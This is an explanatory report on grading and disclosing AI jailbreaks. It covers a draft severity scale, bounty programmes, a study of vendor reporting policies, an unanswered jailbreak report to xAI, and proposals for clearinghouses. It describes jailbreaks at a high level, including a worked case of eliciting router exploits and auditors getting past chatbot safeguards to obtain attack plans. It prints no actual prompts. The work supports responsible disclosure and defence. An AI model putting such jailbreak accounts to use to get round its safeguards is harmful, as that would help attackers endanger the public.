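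The table shows how her finding would score when she reports it, after someone posts the method online with a script that automates the retries, and after another company releases a free model that can write all 30 exploits when simply asked:

| Axis | When she reports it | After someone posts it | After the free model comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | Zero, so scoring stops |
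| Breadth | Middling: many targets, one kind of task | Middling | – |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | High | – |
| Discoverability | Zero | Full marks | – |

The ten failures probably wouldn't reduce her score for capability gain by much. An attacker can run each exploit to see whether it works, so finding the working ones doesn't take much expertise.

The jailbreak's severity grade is highest after someone posts it and falls to CJS-0 when the free model comes out. Router owners are in the most danger at that point, because anyone can now get the exploits without a jailbreak. The low grade is still reasonable for Anthropic, because repairing Fable 5 would no longer protect the owners. But a router manufacturer would be seriously mistaken to read CJS-0 as "no danger".

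### Adding the scores

Adding ranks can give misleading results. A grader may know that a jailbreak scored 3 for breadth is broader than one scored 2, but that doesn't mean one extra point for breadth is worth one extra point for discoverability.

There is a good argument for adding the points in this case. The harm from a jailbreak is roughly the product of how much it adds to each attack, how many targets it works on and how many people can use it. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, and Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit". If each extra point stood for, say, a tripling of risk, adding points would be the correct method. The rule about zero capability gain also fits, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

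But a point would have to multiply the risk by the same amount on every axis, and Anthropic gives no data showing that it does. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4. A secret technique that gives experts an entirely new ability against one target might score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. A public prompt that gives a slight advantage with almost any task might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. If each point tripled the risk, the public prompt would be 6,561 times as dangerous. That could be true if thousands of people used the prompt for serious crimes, or badly wrong if the secret technique's one target were a national payment system.

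Now suppose a grader decides the public prompt gives no advantage. The score for capability gain falls from 1 to 0, and the finding drops from 13 points out of 16 to CJS-0. Capability gain is the hardest part to judge, yet a one-point change in it has the largest effect on the result. A company has a strong incentive to choose zero, and two honest experts could easily disagree about the score.

The axes also overlap. A jailbreak that works with one short prompt is easy to use, and other people are more likely to find it by accident, so its simplicity can raise its score on two axes.

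0DIN, which runs a bounty for jailbreaks, relies more on measurement and less on judgment. It gives each technique a score from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score depends on how many models and vendors the technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. For some subjects, a standard test checks each answer for particular technical details, and an answer about anthrax must score at least 70% before a researcher submits the finding. Anyone who repeats the test on the same answer should get much the same result. But the test only checks what the answer contains, so an answer copied from a public source could presumably pass without giving anyone new help.

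0DIN and Anthropic could also disagree about a jailbreak that works on every company's model. 0DIN would score it higher for affecting more vendors. On the CJS scale, a developer might argue that attackers gain nothing from its model because the same jailbreak works on a rival's. Anthropic could rule out this argument by specifying that the baseline includes only what other models do without a jailbreak.

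### Should a secret jailbreak score lower?

Anthropic gives a jailbreak zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. This is a reasonable measure of the immediate danger, because criminals can't use a method they don't know. It also helps a developer with several reports prioritize the one already circulating online.

A reporter's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding the same jailbreak. Suppose a trusted tester discovers a one-line jailbreak in ten minutes and tells only Anthropic. Anthropic's wording supports a score of zero, because she kept the technique confidential, but it also supports full marks, because the technique is so easy to find that it might as well be public. The higher score is surely the better answer, since a criminal could also find the jailbreak in ten minutes.

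A lower score could also discourage people from reporting privately, which is a problem if Anthropic wants coordinated disclosure. A tester who thinks the company is taking too long can make her finding more severe, and probably more urgent, by publishing it.

The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, avoids much of this by using a group of base metrics for characteristics that stay constant over time and across users' systems, and a separate group for the current threat. Anthropic could do the same by scoring how hard a technique is to find and recording separately whether anyone has published it. Whether the tester kept the technique private would then affect how quickly Anthropic had to act, but not the jailbreak's severity score.

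### Who sets the baseline

Graders measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so the result depends on which tools they choose and how thoroughly they test them. For Amazon's finding, Anthropic picked the models and ran the tests. Under the draft, a result like that would end the scoring at CJS-0. The government could still have objected that nobody had tried the technique on harder flaws, and the scale can't settle that objection because it grades only what a jailbreak has been shown to do.

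The baseline also changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum noted in February that an advanced hacking capability may later become "commonplace defensive practice". A jailbreak graded CJS-3 in July could deserve CJS-1 by December without any repair, because rival models have improved. A grade without a date is therefore almost meaningless, and companies have a reason to delay repairs.

It would help if developers agreed every few months on a fixed list of public tools and models, the number of attempts each one gets, and a set of unpublished flaws to test them on. An outside body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could run the tests. The developer would still know its own model best, but it could no longer choose the comparison after seeing the finding.

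Resilient Cyber similarly argues that if AI companies maintain the scale that grades their own products, people will doubt the grades, as they would if software vendors scored their own vulnerabilities, which some do. It would prefer an independent organisation to maintain the scale, and considers OWASP the most natural choice because OWASP is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Its author discloses being a founding member of that project. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the NSA and NIST, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the AI companies' control without removing their influence.

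### Lessons from CVSS

CVSS gave the software industry a common way to rate the severity of flaws, but many organisations also used it to decide what to fix first, a task it is poorly suited to. A base score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the vulnerable machine is connected to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since issued a directive that replaces CVSS-based repair deadlines for US federal agencies with a decision method that considers more of these circumstances.

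Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that prioritise with it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. But its estimates don't account for which of a hospital's machines matter most.

Resilient Cyber expects the jailbreak scale to have the same problem, because none of its axes covers what the model is connected to. A technique that may get some rude messages out of a shop's customer service chatbot could shut down a company's servers if used on a model that has permission to run them.

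This criticism applies more to companies that build on a model than to the developer. Thousands of organisations each had to decide when to repair Log4Shell on their own machines, whereas Anthropic can repair its classifier once for everybody. Anthropic can also search its own records to see whether anyone has used a technique, which few software vendors can do. Whether a technique has been used would be worth adding to the scale, since a jailbreak that criminals are already using deserves attention before one that they might use.

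Reducing a jailbreak to a single level also loses information. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* notes that CVSS has thousands of possible combinations of metrics but only 101 scores, so many different flaws get the same score. The CJS scale has five levels. If each axis had five possible scores, 500 combinations with some capability gain would have to share those levels. A secret technique that requires expertise could get the same level as a public one that beginners can use, although the developer might need to call in specialists for the first and update a filter for the second. Publishing the four scores alongside the level would avoid most of this problem.

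### Reporting a cyber jailbreak

Along with the draft, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. Anthropic did not mention a reward in its announcement. Unlike Anthropic's biology bounty, the programme does not require researchers to apply first.

An open programme suits cybersecurity better than biology because testers can demonstrate an exploit on their own computers and Anthropic doesn't have to give them a list of dangerous questions. The programme also gives students with no government contacts somewhere to send a jailbreak. Because it doesn't pay, though, it will probably attract fewer of the people who could spend three weeks on a jailbreak, and a criminal might pay for the same work.

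The scale could help these researchers argue their case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds that companies dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timelines for updating safeguards. With four separate scores, a researcher can at least see where she and the company disagree. If Anthropic gives her finding a zero for capability gain, she can ask which model produced the same result and test that model herself. The scale would help more if each severity level came with a deadline for a response.

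### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, also in the style of CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft.

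The Forum can bring in companies that Anthropic's announcement didn't name as partners. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members don't necessarily grade their own reports with the framework, and Google and OpenAI could use it while continuing to exclude most jailbreaks from their public bounties.

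The members could already use common grades. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. A company that warned the others about a new jailbreak could include a grade, and the others could test the jailbreak on their own models. Their results might well differ, because a jailbreak that needs a dozen tries on one model may work immediately on another.

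Moving the work to the Forum doesn't answer Resilient Cyber's objection about ownership, since the Forum's members make the models. The Forum also leaves out developers whose products affect the grades. Moonshot AI isn't a member, but Anthropic used Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 as part of the baseline in June. A stronger free model from Moonshot could lower the grade of a jailbreak in any member's product.

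## Reports with nowhere to go: 264 vendors' policies and proposals for a clearinghouse

A company can grade a jailbreak only if it accepts the report, and many AI vendors have no way to receive one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, reports that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

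### How the study counted

Piao and colleagues took the vendors from lists of products published by the market research company Gartner in nine categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. They counted each company once and left out firms that only put somebody else's chatbot on their website. They searched for each vendor's policy in the standard file where websites list security contacts, on the main bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 documents, some of which gave only an email address and a few lines of text.

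They then split the AI-related text from 48 vendors into 422 passages and labelled each by theme, such as what the vendor excluded and why. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and largely agreed, with a score of 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

The 36% figure is a poor guide to what happens to jailbreak reports. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. A company that builds a writing app on OpenAI's model can't retrain that model, so reporting a jailbreak to the company would do little good unless it passed the report on. The study recommends that such companies either forward reports or say whose model they use. A more worrying finding is that about half of the model providers, which could act on a jailbreak, did not mention AI flaws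 at all.

### What the policies accept and exclude

The study counted how often policies listed each type of finding as in or out of scope. These are the most telling results:

| Finding | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
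| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the general pattern is fairly clear. Only 11 vendors mentioned jailbreaks, and three of them (27%) put them in scope. Vendors nearly always accepted findings that their policies described by their effect on security, such as a data leak, whatever trick caused it. They were much less likely to accept findings described by what the model wrote.

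Of the vendors that excluded AI findings, eight said the findings had no demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said they could not reliably reproduce the problem, and four considered the risk low. Only two said they could not patch the problem, so OpenAI's 2023 explanation, that model safety issues lack a discrete fix, was unusual.

Vendors that accepted AI findings generally valued them at least as highly as other flaws. Of 33 bounties that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine mostly paid more and four paid less.

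### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues call 46 of the vendors proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, invited AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, added AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight took AI issues through a separate channel that paid nothing. OpenAI was one of them, because the study covers policies up to August 2025 and OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026.

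The largest group, 115 vendors, had a policy or contact address but did not mention AI. These vendors may still accept reports about AI. For example, the vendor of the coding tool Cursor patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy did not mention AI.

The study calls the remaining 103 vendors restrictive. Seven of them, including the travel site Tripadvisor, explicitly refused AI reports, and the other 96 had no reporting channel. Researchers have no way to report an AI flaw to either group, but grouping them is a little misleading, because a start-up that never published a contact address probably hasn't taken any position on AI flaws.

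### Where "inherent to product features" comes from

The study takes its title from Google's rules for reporting abuse risks, which say that such risks "are often inherent to product features". Piao and colleagues quote the line to show how vendors justify excluding harmful content, and at one point insert "[AI]" before "product features". They also think the line, together with a statement from OpenAI, suggests that vendors knowingly ship products they can never fix, at least not directly.

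Google, however, wrote the line to introduce the programme that pays for reports of abuse risks, such as the unlimited contact lookup. The same rules exclude jailbreaks separately, in a table that does not use this argument.

So the sentence gives Google no excuse for turning jailbreaks away. The misreading does not affect the study's counts.

### Incidents and research papers

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and with papers from four computer security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The papers, like the policies, mostly concerned technical attacks. More than half were about fooling a model with altered inputs, poisoning its training data or extracting the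 model itself.

Some of this mismatch comes from the sources. Journalists notice when a chatbot says something racist but may never learn that somebody copied a model, and security conferences publish papers on security. The study acknowledges both biases. A large number of incidents also doesn't show that a bug bounty would help, since a newspaper may run ten stories about chatbots inventing facts without giving a developer anything specific to repair. The study recommends only that vendors track content problems and share data with outside researchers, not that they treat every such problem as a vulnerability.

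It also concludes that vendors addressed AI flaws after researchers did and after incidents had occurred. The broad order is plausible, since the database has incidents from as early as 2012 and the first policy to mention AI, Tripadvisor's, dates from 2018. Individual dates are less reliable. The study dates a note about prompt injection from the software company Asana to 2020, but Willison did not name the attack until 2022.

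### The unanswered report to xAI

Even a company with the right contact address may not reply to a report. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

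He had used the right channel, since a contact file on xAI's website, valid until June 2026, gives the same safety address for reporting jailbreaks. The company, now called SpaceXAI, does not appear to have given its own account of what happened to his report. It also did not respond when Axios asked about a different jailbreak, found by the security company Mindgard (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026).

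Barton-Cooper had no way to know whether SpaceXAI had understood the problem, fixed it or deleted his email. Staff could have read it and added his examples to a classifier's training data without telling him, and FAR.AI's tests suggest that the company improved its biological safeguards between two later versions of Grok.

SpaceXAI does engage with some outsiders. For GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), auditors for the US Congress used common techniques to get past the safeguards on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Each chatbot took under 12 hours to produce a workable plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Officials from all four companies gave interviews, and the companies also supplied written comments. An individual researcher can't expect the same attention, even if his finding is just as dangerous.

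### Confidentiality, private grading and liability

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak has two bad choices. She can join a private bounty and accept its lasting confidentiality terms, or publish and risk helping criminals. They slightly overstate the problem, because Anthropic and SpaceXAI both have addresses where people outside their bounties can report jailbreaks, though neither company commits to any particular response.

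The confidentiality terms cause particular trouble when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. A tester who reports one through Anthropic's biology bounty may not be free to warn OpenAI. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks has no confidentiality agreement and explicitly lets researchers tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure on Anthropic after the government's action against Fable 5. That may be part of the reason, but Anthropic also has more to keep confidential in biology, where it gives testers a list of dangerous questions.

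They object to private grading because developers like to announce that a model has withstood outside testing, and confirming a universal jailbreak would contradict that claim. This gives a company a reason to grade a finding too low. That doesn't prove any company has done so, but outsiders can't check without seeing the criteria or the grades.

Researchers may also worry about their legal position, because trying to get harmful answers can break a developer's usage rules. A safe harbour written for security research may not cover jailbreaks if the security programme excludes them. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour terms in 67% of policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not.

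The liability argument is that a report can be used against the developer in court. Suppose a company receives a report in October that its model explains how to make a poison, and somebody uses the explanation in December. The victims' lawyers could use the report to show that the company knew. Without it, they would have to show that the company should have known. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that records of a model's risks might "help plaintiffs establish negligence", and conclude that developers have a perverse reason not to acknowledge reports. They add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of SB 3444, a bill that would limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI later retreated from its support.

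OpenAI's testimony shows that a developer cares about liability, but it doesn't show that any developer has ignored a report because of it. Ignoring an email is also a poor way to avoid a record, since the sender keeps a copy, and a court might think worse of a company that received a warning and did nothing. Fear of liability better explains why a company might not open a reporting channel at all. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because SpaceXAI, Google and Meta all invite reports of software flaws, which create the same kind of evidence.

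### The developers' side

One reason for developers to keep these programmes small is the volume of reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute warned that sorting and managing the reports could be costly, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google has already paused part of its open-source bounty because of a surge in automated submissions.

The cost of handling reports depends mostly on how many need an expert. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 jailbreak reports a month and spends 20 minutes on each. That takes about 333 hours, or two full-time staff, which a large AI company can easily afford. If 50 of the reports then need two days each from a chemist or biologist, the company needs about five more people, who are much harder to hire. The developer therefore has good reason to limit which reports get a full assessment, but it should still answer the people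 who sent the other 950.

Leaks are a more serious concern, since a good report about a weapons jailbreak contains the method and some of the dangerous answers, and everyone who handles it could leak it. Longpre and colleagues, who want much more sharing, accept that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place would create a target for attackers. As with the biology bounties, though, the risk of a leak is a weaker reason for secrecy once the company has fixed the flaw.

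Google has also pointed out that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates. This matters a great deal when only the first reporter gets paid, but much less when the company just wants to fix the problem. Duplicates can even be useful, because if ten people independently report the same jailbreak, criminals can probably find it too, and the company should fix it quickly.

### The UK agencies' principles

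In September 2025 the two British agencies proposed principles for programmes that deal with safeguard bypasses. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the agencies drew partly on the AI Security Institute's work judging a public competition to attack AI agents. They distinguish bounty programmes from disclosure programmes and say that both need a mature security process, or the developer may mishandle the reports.

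Infosecurity Magazine lists three main principles. The scope should make clear to participants what counts as success. The developer should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. That would keep it from paying for jailbreaks its own staff could easily have found. Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. With an identifier, Barton-Cooper could at least have asked xAI what had happened to a particular report.

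Under these principles the developer writes the scope and so decides which findings count. A developer could follow all of the principles and still exclude every jailbreak that helps with fraud. The agencies left open how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be used, and how public the programmes should be.

### Published rubrics with appeals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep grading reports but require them to publish their criteria for a severe jailbreak. The criteria should be detailed enough for an outside expert in biology or cybersecurity to tell whether a finding qualifies. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale already provides some such criteria for hacking.

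Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with the grade given to her finding could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and the overrides would appear in published statistics. If experts raised the grades of 12 findings in a year and the company overruled nine of those decisions, readers would learn that it usually rejected independent advice, without learning anything about the jailbreaks.

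The company would still make the final decision on what counts. It would also choose which harms the rubric covered, so an appeal couldn't help someone reporting a harm it left out. In biology, very precise criteria could also show an attacker which information matters most. A rubric could avoid this by describing the kind of help a model gives, such as solving a problem that usually stops beginners, without naming the problem.

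### FLARE-AI

A researcher whose jailbreak works on many models may have to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that they had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three allowed anonymous reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

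Their free tool, FLARE-AI, replaces these forms with one. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It directs people with such material to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Everyone else answers a few required questions and as many optional ones as they like. The tool then produces a report that other computer systems can read and suggests where to send it. It doesn't store reports centrally by default, which reduces the risk of a leak.

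One place to send reports is the coordination centre CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there and on a related AI security team will review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies "if warranted". They can also issue CVE identifiers.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, so the researcher who found the rental fraud gang's role-play prompt could complete the form without arguing about whether it was a vulnerability. CERT/CC decides whether to coordinate a response, and it might consider the prompt outside its work. Each developer decides whether to repair anything, and OpenAI might still apply its usual exclusion. When the tool launched on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its main advantage for someone in Barton-Cooper's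 position is that an independent body could also have the report and ask the developer about it.

### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports all year and check who was submitting them. It would grade each jailbreak against a common rubric, with outside specialists checking the dangerous answers. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an agreed delay, it would help the researcher publish, pay her from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models.

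This kind of sharing makes sense because jailbreaks often transfer between models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

The clearinghouse, rather than any single developer, would decide what counted as severe. Developers would keep some influence, since they would help write the rubric and pay the rewards. They would also still control the repairs.

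CERT/CC's model may give a clearinghouse less leverage over jailbreaks than over software. When a software company ignores a flaw, publishing the details can help customers protect themselves, for instance by disconnecting a vulnerable machine. If a developer ignores a jailbreak that yields instructions for a nerve agent, publishing the method would help attackers and be of little use to the public. The clearinghouse could instead announce how many days a named model has had an unrepaired jailbreak of the highest severity, without describing the jailbreak.

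0DIN, a private company, already does part of this work. Its *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak that gets past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, and 0DIN decides what qualifies. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, so 0DIN is unlikely to attract many people who could win that prize.

The US government also has a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, directed the Treasury to set it up to find these vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. In announcing Gold Eagle, the White House (2026) described using AI to find flaws in the software that banks, utilities and other important services run, but did not mention jailbreaks of AI models.

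Extending Gold Eagle to jailbreaks might be easier than building a new clearinghouse. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that Gold Eagle receives outside reports through a platform developed with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, apparently the same one that connects FLARE-AI to CERT/CC. But the government would control the clearinghouse, and after the dispute over Fable 5, a developer might fear that a report to the government would lead to another shutdown, and a researcher might not want to cause one.

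### Legal duties

These remedies all rely on developers' cooperation. The British principles are advice, FLARE-AI can deliver a report but cannot make anyone act on it, and the executive order describes Gold Eagle as a voluntary collaboration with industry.

Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as part of a move towards compulsory incident reporting. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, which is different from requiring them to accept jailbreak reports from strangers. Barton-Cooper's finding was also not obviously an incident, because he showed what the model could be made to explain before anyone was known to have used it. FLARE-AI does not format reports for regulators, although some of the organisations that receive its reports can pass them on.
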